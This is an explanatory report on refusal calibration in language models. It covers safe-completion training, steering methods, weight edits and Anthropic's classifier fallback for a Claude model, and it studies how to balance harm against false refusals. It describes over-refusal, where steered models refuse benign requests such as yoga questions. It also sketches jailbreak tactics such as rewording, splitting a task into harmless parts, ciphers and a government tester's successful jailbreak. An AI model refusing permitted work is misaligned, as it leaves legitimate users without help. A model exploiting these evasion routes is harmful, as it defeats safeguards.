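Suppose the reward for a response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A full answer to a dangerous question that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. A partial answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so training favours the partial answer.

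OpenAI also changed the test in its illegal activity policy from whether a prompt seeks advice on wrongdoing to whether the response would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of common car theft methods. It should still refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

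Unlike the expected-value formula, the reward leaves out the probability of malice. If helpfulness follows √*a* and the safety score falls as 1 − *a*², the reward is highest at a level of 0.45, whoever is asking. That is close to the best level at break-even, but for a flagged request, answering at 0.45 would be about 9 units worse than refusing. The safety model's input includes the prompt, so it can give lower scores to answers to suspiciously worded requests, but the reward has no term for the base rate or the sender's history. OpenAI later partly filled this gap by giving GPT-6 Astra a more conservative refusal boundary for high-risk users.

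The reward also can't fall below zero, so a severe violation earns the same as a safe but useless reply. A full answer with a 30% chance of being a severe violation would earn 0.7 on average, more than the safe partial answer's 0.6. A developer who thinks a harmful answer is 5,000 times as bad as a false refusal would not take that risk. This is one reason to keep a separate classifier behind a model trained this way.

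### What the comparisons found

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. It compared two pairs of models, generating four answers per prompt from each model. The models in the controlled pair differed only in the kind of safety training they received, not the amount, so comparing them isolates the method's effect. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, data and general ability, which could account for much of the difference in their results.

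In the controlled pair, automated graders found the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated safety by their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's policy, and chose the more helpful answer or declared a tie.

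| | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production pair, o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Production pair, GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled results suggest that the method made answers much more helpful and modestly safer. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe also fell, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

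OpenAI ran a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled pair, both models were about equally safe, and safe-completion raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. In the production pair, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because this second comparison uses the production pair, it can't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completion.

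Milder failures would also raise the threshold. If the average loss from a harmful answer fell in the same proportion, from 5,000 units to about 1,700, the break-even probability would rise from 0.02% to 0.06%. A developer could then answer more borderline requests without increasing the expected loss from each one.

### Safe-completion since GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the research, states that every GPT-5 model uses safe-completion. It reports that the faster model, gpt-5-main, handled requests for illegal advice better than GPT-4o, and attributes the improvement to this method. But gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists "refusal or safe completion" as the responses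 to restricted categories of request.

By September 2026, the safe completion rate had become the main measure in OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines it as the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break the safety policies. The measure has separate versions for users under 18, with stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, and for AI agents, whose actions matter as well as their words.

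A bare refusal passes this test, so the rate doesn't measure whether the model gave useful partial help. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models on both measures. Like the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, these comparisons are between whole models, so the controlled experiment of 2025 is still better evidence for the method.

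### General answers can still be harmful

Safe-completion relies on the assumption that general information accounts for little of the harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. It sorted the answers to the dual-use prompts by the kind of help given, leaving out refusals, which were very rare.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe |
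|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the request | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an answer without any procedure can still reveal useful mechanisms or weak points. Models were also less consistently safe on tasks that asked for explanations or troubleshooting than on tasks that asked for plans and procedures. If an attacker lacks a general explanation, most of the harm comes from supplying it, so limiting the answer to that explanation prevents little harm.

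Changing the task worked better than making the answer vaguer. For instance, if somebody asks how to get into a locked account, the model can explain the service's official recovery process in full, which helps the owner but gives a thief very little.

The comparison doesn't prove that changing the task caused the difference, because the models may have given high-level answers to the riskier prompts. The grading is also uncertain. On dual-use prompts, the automated grader's harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 for an individual human.

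In the same test, when a model's answers to the benign and dual-use versions of a task were both safe, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less helpful on a scale from 0 to 1. Models can therefore leave out the dangerous part of an answer and keep most of its value, at least as the grader measured it, but they don't do so reliably. When the team put each dual-use request in five wordings, only 53% of the sets got five safe answers, and 25% got a mixture of safe and unsafe ones. An attacker can therefore sometimes get an unsafe answer by rewording a request several times.

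GPT-5.4 gave the most useful safe answers to dual-use prompts. When the team showed it the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would suit them, it tended to choose a limited answer or a refusal. Its main problem was carrying out that choice while writing. An output classifier could catch some of these failures.

### Harmless parts that add up

A user can ask for one safe part of a task after another. This is especially risky under the kind of harm curve that favours giving a single partial answer. If *H* = 5,000*a*², an answer at level 0.2 does 200 units of harm, and a grader that scores five such answers separately would count 1,000 units. But if the answers cover different parts of the task, an attacker can combine them into a full answer, which does 5,000 units of harm.

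The developer can correct this by tracking the total level of detail across the conversation. The first answer at level 0.2 then adds 200 units of harm, and the fifth adds 1,800. At the break-even probability, the best total level is still about 0.40, so the model should stop after two such answers.

The reward in OpenAI's safe-completion training has no term for what earlier answers revealed. The company's more recent tests do cover longer conversations. OpenAI says Astra improved on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also tests a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and uses simulated attackers that adjust their approach after each reply.

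These tests are closer to real misuse than single prompts, but a conversation that gradually reveals a violent plan is easier to recognise than a series of ordinary chemistry questions that reveal no plan. Uppaal and colleagues used only single prompts, so their results don't measure the problem. Tracking also fails if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer should therefore set the level of detail for each answer as if the sender already had the other parts.

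### Omissions that users can't see

A partial answer can be worse than a refusal if the user takes it to be complete. A user who is told about three of the ten vulnerabilities in a program, without being warned that the list is incomplete, may fix those three and assume that the program is safe. At the break-even probability, the best partial answer in the example is worth 0.47 units. Refusing would be better if one benign user in ten took the answer to be complete and lost more than 4.7 units as a result (about $24 at $5 a unit).

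Users may prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people a benign or malicious reason for asking each question, then had them rate prewritten responses. Participants preferred full answers, even when their assigned reason was malicious. Of the four kinds of refusal, they preferred "partial compliance", which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as satisfaction.

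The study defines partial compliance as a deliberately vague response that looks cooperative and doesn't tell the user that the model is declining. Participants rated the responses immediately and didn't have to use them, so the ratings would not reflect the harm from a hidden omission. OpenAI's fireworks answer states what it is leaving out and offers alternatives, so it is closer to the study's "redirection". Participants preferred redirection to a flat refusal, but liked it less than partial compliance.

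Stating the omission shows an attacker where the limit is, but a benign user needs the same information to look for the missing part elsewhere. For advice that people will act on, stating the omission is usually worth the risk. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value covers being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that silently shortens an answer would not meet that standard.

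### Polite answers with little in them

Training on graders' scores can also produce answers that sound helpful but contain almost nothing. OpenAI's helpfulness score rewards both direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with alternatives. On its four-point test scale, a bare refusal gets 1 point, a response that only teaches the user about safety gets 2, and one that offers useful alternatives gets 3.

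In the controlled comparison, safe-completion raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point. A model could gain one point just by adding a safety warning to every refusal. The warnings would do no harm, but the higher score would be weak evidence that legitimate users were getting more work done. OpenAI also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of prompts.

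The human reviewers' preference for safe-completion shows that people saw the improvement too, though the popularity of vague answers in Zheng and colleagues' study suggests that the reviewers may also have been judging tone. Graders vary, and the reward models in the same study often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these models undervalue what users want, but a low score may be right for an answer that is vague on purpose.

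Counting partial answers doesn't show how much detail a model gave. Weidener and colleagues found that partial responses to dual-use biology prompts ranged from a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection to harmless information. A disclaimer doesn't make the protocol less detailed, so that response should count as a full answer.

A better test would give benign users a real task and measure how many complete it after receiving a partial answer, a full answer or a refusal. Experts could judge how much each answer would help an attacker. The developer could use these results to estimate *B*(*a*) and *H*(*a*), which can't be estimated from grades for politeness and general helpfulness.

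### How refusal wording affects false refusals

The wording of responses in the training data can cause false refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided typical training refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows it. They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals.

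The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered harmless prompts that look risky (XSTest and OKTest) and harmful ones (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

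Removing the stock statement cut false refusals on XSTest from 61% to 29%. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening teaches the model to link refusal with single alarming words. To test this, they added the statement only to training examples containing a chosen word. When the word was "money", the model answered 36% of harmless money questions, down from 60%. Even a neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered from 71% to 44%, so part of the problem comes from repeating a template, whether or not it contains a refusal.

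The effect on safety is less clear. Answers to harmful prompts rose by 4 percentage points on MaliciousInstruct, but average harmful compliance on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts was about the same (20% with reasons only and 21% with both parts). The 4-point rise could still matter if, in the running example, malicious requests resembled MaliciousInstruct and 1% of benign requests resembled XSTest. Training on reasons only would then prevent about 32,000 false refusals a day, saving 32,000 units, but allow 40 more harmful answers. Those answers would cost 200,000 units at 5,000 to 1, which is far more than the saving, but only 2,000 units at 50 to 1.

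The main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and very little safety training, so a developer of a larger model would have to repeat the experiment. Reason-only training also makes it less obvious to users that the model has declined. When asked how to blow up a house, one of these models replied that it is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it would not help. Putting the refusal after the reason still tells users that the model has declined, and in the Llama test it achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in false refusals on XSTest that reason-only training did.

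## Steering the model instead of applying a cut-off

Safe-completion training determines how much detail a model gives. *Steering* changes the model's behaviour while it processes a request, by adding to or removing from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Most published methods still amount to a sharp cut-off, even though developers can adjust the strength of steering and so might be able to vary the response gradually. Several methods also make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

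### The refusal direction

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it revises at every layer. A list of 4,096 numbers defines a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the difference between two points defines a direction in that space.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Refusal depended largely on the single direction this produced. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

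*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. The team measured 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech, professional advice and incomplete questions. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, so the team calls them "a shared one-dimensional control knob".

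The test set had 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Strong steering along the hate-speech direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse every prompt, including the benign ones. The directions differed mostly in the wording of the responses they produced. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, which could lead a benign user to keep rewording a question that was already clear.

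These models have at most 72 billion parameters, and most are several years old. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, disrupts simple steering of refusal. The findings may therefore not apply to current reasoning models.

### Four adjustable controls

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to reduce false refusals without affecting justified ones. They computed a false-refusal vector, *w*, from harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "how do I kill a Python process?". This vector overlaps with the true-refusal vector, *v*, which comes from harmful prompts, so removing *w* alone would weaken justified refusals too. They therefore subtracted some or all of the overlap first:

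*w′* = *w* − λ(*v* · *w*)*v*

Here *v* has length 1, and *v* · *w* measures how far *w* points along it. At λ = 1, no overlap remains. With this *w′* removed, Llama 2 7B answered 66% of hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 15%, but only 3% of harmful prompts, up from 2%. A lower λ leaves some overlap, so the model becomes more permissive with both kinds of prompt.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on responses that begin with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. When the model starts a response, it assigns a probability to the refusal token. If that probability is above a threshold *T*, the software inserts the token, and a refusal usually follows. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it, but with a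 high threshold it gives a false date.

The developer can change *T* without retraining. Jain and colleagues also trained separate markers for five categories of refusal, which can be adjusted separately. Only one category concerned safety, but the same method could in principle give requests about pathogens a lower threshold than requests about locks. They warn that the marker's probability may not be well calibrated, so a developer should choose *T* from measured error rates, as with any other score.

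The third control adds a refusal vector only when a detector fires. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call their version CAST. It works in three steps:

1. Compute a condition vector that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.
2. Measure how closely a new prompt's activations align with that vector.
3. If the alignment passes a threshold θ, add the refusal vector at a fixed strength. Otherwise, change nothing.

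With CAST, the model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. For each extra percentage point of harmless prompts it refused, it refused about 46 more points of harmful ones. However, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and few were close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold θ that gave the best F1 score on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a developer would have to reset it for traffic in which malicious requests are rare.

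The fourth control uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large set, where each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked for features that were active while the model refused a plainly dangerous request, and found one that reliably increased refusals. They held that feature at a fixed value, 10 or 12, for every request.

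### What a constant strength changes

The table shows the effect of steering on Phi-3 Mini, with a safety-focused system prompt for comparison. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a test set that includes deceptive prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Discriminability, *d′*, is calculated from the two refusal rates.

| | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts | *d′* | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
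|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 1.8 | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 1.4 | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 1.6 | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 1.3 | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse far more prompts, both safe and unsafe, and made it slightly worse at telling them apart. Holding the feature at 10 raised detection by 32 points and false refusals by 35. In the running example, even at 5,000 to 1, each added point of false refusals has to bring at least 2 points of detection, so the change would not be worthwhile. The trade-off would be better in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer tricky benign prompts than WildGuard. But the model also lost much of its ability in mathematics, and refusals don't explain this, because it refused none of the benchmark questions.

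A simple model shows why a constant strength acts like a threshold. Suppose a model refuses when a request's position along the refusal direction, *x*, is above a fixed point *t*. Steering adds the same amount α to every request, so the model now refuses when

*x* + α > *t*, which is the same as *x* > *t* − α

Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the requests. If the scores follow bell curves, raising them all by 0.17 standard deviations in the running example would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to its best position, giving a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a detection rate of 96.5%. Real models are more complicated, and strong steering also disturbs computations unrelated to refusal.

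The choice of direction can still improve how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Removing Wang and colleagues' vector at λ = 1 raised *d′* between harmful prompts and the hard harmless ones from about 0.95 to 2.3. Lowering λ below 1 mostly reduces one type of error while increasing the other.

Conditional steering brings back an explicit threshold. CAST applies steering at strength α above a threshold θ and none below it, and a refusal token has its own threshold, *T*. The policy could be graded only if the steering strength rose with the estimated risk.

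Even then, the responses may not be graded. Let the strength be α(*s*), which rises with a risk score *s*. If the model still switches from a full answer to a refusal at *t*, it refuses when

*x* + α(*s*) > *t*

This is a cut-off on a new score that combines *x* and *s*. The combination may be a better detector than either one alone, but users still get a full answer or nothing.

Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, using different steering strengths (λ). At λ = 1 the model refused, and at 0.6 it gave full instructions. At 0.8 it offered to help, but then falsely warned that removing the heads could harm the fish's health and advised filleting them instead. That answer gave the cook almost no help. Like any partial answer, one from an intermediate strength is useful only if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. The team measured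 how often models complied at each λ, but not how useful the intermediate answers were.

### Strength that varies with the request

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets the steering strength for each prompt from two measurements. The first is the prompt's position along a rejection direction. Prompts further from refusal need a stronger push to make the model refuse, and the team fitted a line to that relationship. The second is the prompt's position along a harmfulness direction. Prompts that look less harmful get a stronger push towards compliance, which offsets the push towards refusal.

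On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the share of attacks that failed from 38% to 92%, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. It also raised the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model answered from 94% to 98%. Without the second push, the model resisted attacks equally well but answered only 74% of those harmless prompts. Most of the advantage therefore came from measuring harmfulness separately, which is consistent with the combined score above. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, false refusals rose from 5% to 9%.

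*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) learns the adjustment from examples instead of setting its strength by a formula. The method multiplies a prompt's activations by a matrix and adds the result to the activations. Training constrains the matrix so that the result is close to zero for a sample of benign prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. The strength can take any value in between, but training targets only those two extremes, so the method is closer to a soft switch than to a graded policy. It also protects benign users only when their prompts' activations resemble those in the sample.

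A third approach, *Angular Steering* (2025), rotates the activations instead of adding to them. Its constant version can make smaller models incoherent, a risk the adaptive version avoids.

### Comparing the methods fairly

One steering method can look safer than another because it refuses more requests. A fair comparison would set each method's strength so that all refuse the same share of benign requests, then count how many unfamiliar kinds of attack each one stops. It would also test ordinary tasks, since steering can damage answers to requests the model would never refuse. No published comparison does all of this well, but two from 2026 come closer than the original papers.

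*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, it used 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Each prompt had 19 variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 benign counterparts that shared its structure or its alarming words. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Refused harmful prompts | Refused similar benign prompts | Change in MMLU score (points) |
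|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 1.6% | – |
| Constant strength | 90.3% | 48.5% | −16.5 |
| Conditional (CAST) | 72.5% | 19.7% | −1.3 |
| Adaptive (AdaSteer) | 85.3% | 16.9% | −6.0 |
| Adaptive (AlphaSteer) | 79.8% | 10.4% | −7.0 |

The methods have different false-refusal rates, so the table doesn't give a full ranking. AlphaSteer did better than CAST, though, refusing more harmful prompts and fewer benign ones on all four models. Constant steering had the highest detection rate, but it gained only about 1.3 points of detection for each point of false refusals. The benign prompts are deliberately similar to harmful ones, so all the methods would refuse far fewer requests in ordinary traffic.

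CAST does best in the last column. Its switch presumably fires on few exam questions, so it leaves most ordinary requests alone, whereas the adaptive methods can alter the activations of any request. If a 7-point fall meant that the answers to 7% of benign requests in the running example changed from right to wrong, at a cost of 1 unit each, the loss would be about 700,000 units a day, twice the total cost of refusing every flagged request. Exam questions are a rough guide to everyday use, but the calculation shows that a small loss across all requests can outweigh a large improvement on rare ones.

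Ability tests don't reveal false refusals either. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, while refusals of the similar benign prompts rose from 3% to 29%.

The other comparison concerns a change to the model itself. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) first looked for the model's refusal *circuit*, the small set of components that most affects whether it refuses. They trained two copies of the model to respond in opposite ways, changing only the weights in the circuit. They then multiplied the difference between the copies' weights by a chosen strength and added the result to the original model's weights. The edit changes less than 5% of the weights and needs no extra computation when the model runs.

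The experiments covered six models and five categories of harm. The table shows results for two of the models on requests about planning crimes. The unrestricted edit changes the same type of weights without first finding the circuit.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused | Harmful refused | *d′* | Gemma 3 4B: harmless refused | Harmful refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2% | 42.2% | 2.1 | 0.4% | 34.8% | 2.3 |
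| Constant steering | 25.0% | 84.6% | 1.7 | 68.0% | 90.2% | 0.8 |
| Conditional (CAST) | 1.8% | 81.8% | 3.0 | 19.4% | 78.4% | 1.6 |
| Unrestricted edit | 15.4% | 86.0% | 2.1 | 3.0% | 83.0% | 2.8 |
| Circuit-restricted edit | 2.6% | 83.6% | 2.9 | 2.8% | 90.8% | 3.2 |

Constant steering made both models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. CAST did about as well as the circuit-restricted edit on Llama but much worse on Gemma, so its value depends on how well its switch works in a particular model. On Llama 3.2 1B, CAST and constant steering both refused 48.6% of harmless and 65.4% of harmful prompts about crime, which suggests that the switch was on for every prompt. On Llama 3.2 3B, CAST refused only 41.2% of harmful prompts, so the switch probably missed many of them.

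Kasliwal and colleagues capped false refusals at 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice, where the boundary is less clear. Across crime, legal advice and sexual content, CAST exceeded these caps in 7 of 18 combinations of model and category, and the team's own circuit-restricted edit exceeded them in 4. These counts overstate the difference between the methods, because the team used the caps to choose the strength of its own edit but tuned the other methods to reach similar detection rates.

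Editing Llama 3.1 8B for one category at a time also raised its refusal rate on unfamiliar prompts from WildJailbreak, from 32% to between 53% and 92%, depending on the category. MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original, though one edit cut the model's score for following precise instructions by 8.5 points. The paper doesn't report CAST's results on WildJailbreak in the same comparison, and each result comes from a single training run.

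CAST did poorly against some disguised attacks in Zhao and colleagues' tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it stopped every attack of two kinds but none that hid the request in a cipher. AdaSteer, which Zhao and colleagues had tuned on a small set of jailbreaks, stopped 82% of the cipher attacks. The test included none of those jailbreak prompts, but it may have included the same kinds of attack.

The edits affected more than the topics they were named for. After the edit for crime, Llama 3.1 8B refused all the legal-advice prompts in another test set, up from 65%. A developer who wanted stricter answers about crime and more open ones about the law could not rely on this method.

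These studies mostly compare steering methods with one another, with prompts or with weight edits. Developers most need a comparison with a detector that refuses every request it flags. Suppose the detector in the running example triggered steering instead, and the steered model refused 90% of flagged requests. False refusals would fall from 99,990 a day to about 90,000, but harmful answers would rise from 50 to 145. The daily cost would be about 815,000 units, compared with 350,000 for refusing every flagged request. Once a request has been flagged, steering is better than a plain refusal only if it produces a useful partial answer, which none of these experiments measured.

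### What a developer can check afterwards

When a detector flags a request, the developer can log the time, the score and the threshold. The user can learn that a safeguard intervened and can then appeal, and successful appeals help the developer estimate the false-refusal rate. The developer can log CAST's switch and the refusal token in the same way. Jain and colleagues note that the token can also show which type of refusal occurred.

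Steering at a constant strength leaves no such record, because it affects every response and nothing marks the ones it changed. Kasliwal and colleagues describe their edit as fully auditable, since anyone with the model's files can see which weights changed and by how much. This makes it easier to check what the developer did to the model, but a user still can't tell from it whether the edit caused a particular refusal. An edit also applies to everyone who uses that copy of the model, so giving verified users a different threshold would require running a second copy.

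A weakened answer is the hardest case to audit. A user who gets a vague reply may blame the question or the model's ability, and has no refusal to appeal. Anthropic's hidden interventions of June 2026 raised the same concern. The developer's count of false refusals would stay low while legitimate users got worse answers.

A developer who uses graded steering can reduce the problem by logging the risk score and steering strength for every request, and telling users when the strength is high enough to affect their answer. The developer can also rerun a random sample of benign requests with steering off and have reviewers compare the two answers without knowing which is which. As with false positives, a sample of 10,000 requests is enough to measure a rate of about 1%. Without this comparison, the developer cannot know how much the steering harms benign users, and so cannot tell whether its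 strength is right.

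## How Anthropic set and reset the thresholds of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed its refusal policy three times in the next two months. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, with fewer safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and that they would flag some harmless requests.

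The classifiers were broadest in biology and chemistry, where most requests fell back to Opus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. Its new models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

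Such a low threshold was acceptable because flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. A benign user whose request was flagged lost only the improvement that Fable would have brought. Refusing flagged requests would have prevented almost no extra harm, because attackers could already ask Opus directly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how much a benign user loses through fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 switched to Opus in 20.9% of trials. If the switches caused the whole difference, they made about 18% of those trials fail, whereas refusing would have made all of them fail. The loss from fallback would then be about a fifth of the loss from refusing, which happens to match the 0.2 units assumed earlier for a weaker answer. However, the trials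 that switched may have been unusually hard, and part of the difference may be chance.

Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal by default and had to set up the fallback themselves. In a test of graduate-level science questions by the testing company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.2% with fallback and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures.

### The safety margin

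Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the "safety margin", which widens as the threshold falls, and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin helps protect against jailbreaks that make a harmful request look only slightly safer. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a malicious request's score by one standard deviation in the running example, with the usual bell curves. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the jailbreak reduces the detection rate from 95% to 74%. If the developer lowers the threshold until the false-positive rate is 4%, the same jailbreak reduces the detection rate from 98.7% to 89%. The wider margin therefore raises the detection rate by about 4 percentage points for undisguised requests and 15 for disguised ones, so a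 developer who tests only undisguised requests will undervalue it.

Fable 5 resisted attack better than earlier models. An automated attacker, which could restart whenever a classifier blocked it, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8. In a public contest with similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each effective on only one task. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

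In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
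| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

The categories depend on how much harm each kind of error would do, as well as the chance of malice. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more. In the high-risk category, legitimate work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request cannot prove either.

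Anthropic also distinguishes flaws that other models can find from those that only Fable could find. This distinction follows the cost formula but is hard to apply to a request, because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone finds it.

### What the fallback rate leaves out

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct detections as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate, although a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US described it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. Most of the sessions in the average probably have nothing to do with security, and the practitioner said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing.

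It also counts each session once, however many requests the session contains. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a 5% rate per session would mean a 0.26% rate per request.

Some users may trigger the safeguards constantly even if the average rate is low. Suppose 5% of sessions concern security or biology and 80% of those fall back, along with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate would be 4.95%, so Anthropic's statement would be true even though specialists in those fields lost access to Fable in most of their sessions.

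Tests by other organisations suggest that fallbacks were concentrated in this way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, collects several of the results below. The other figures are Anthropic's.

| Measurement of Fable 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, early data | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis, ten tests of useful work | Fallback on about 8% of tasks |
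| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding | Fallback in 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | Refusal or fallback on about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Refusal of nearly 100% |
| Anthropic's benign prompts on sensitive subjects | Refusal of 0.01% |

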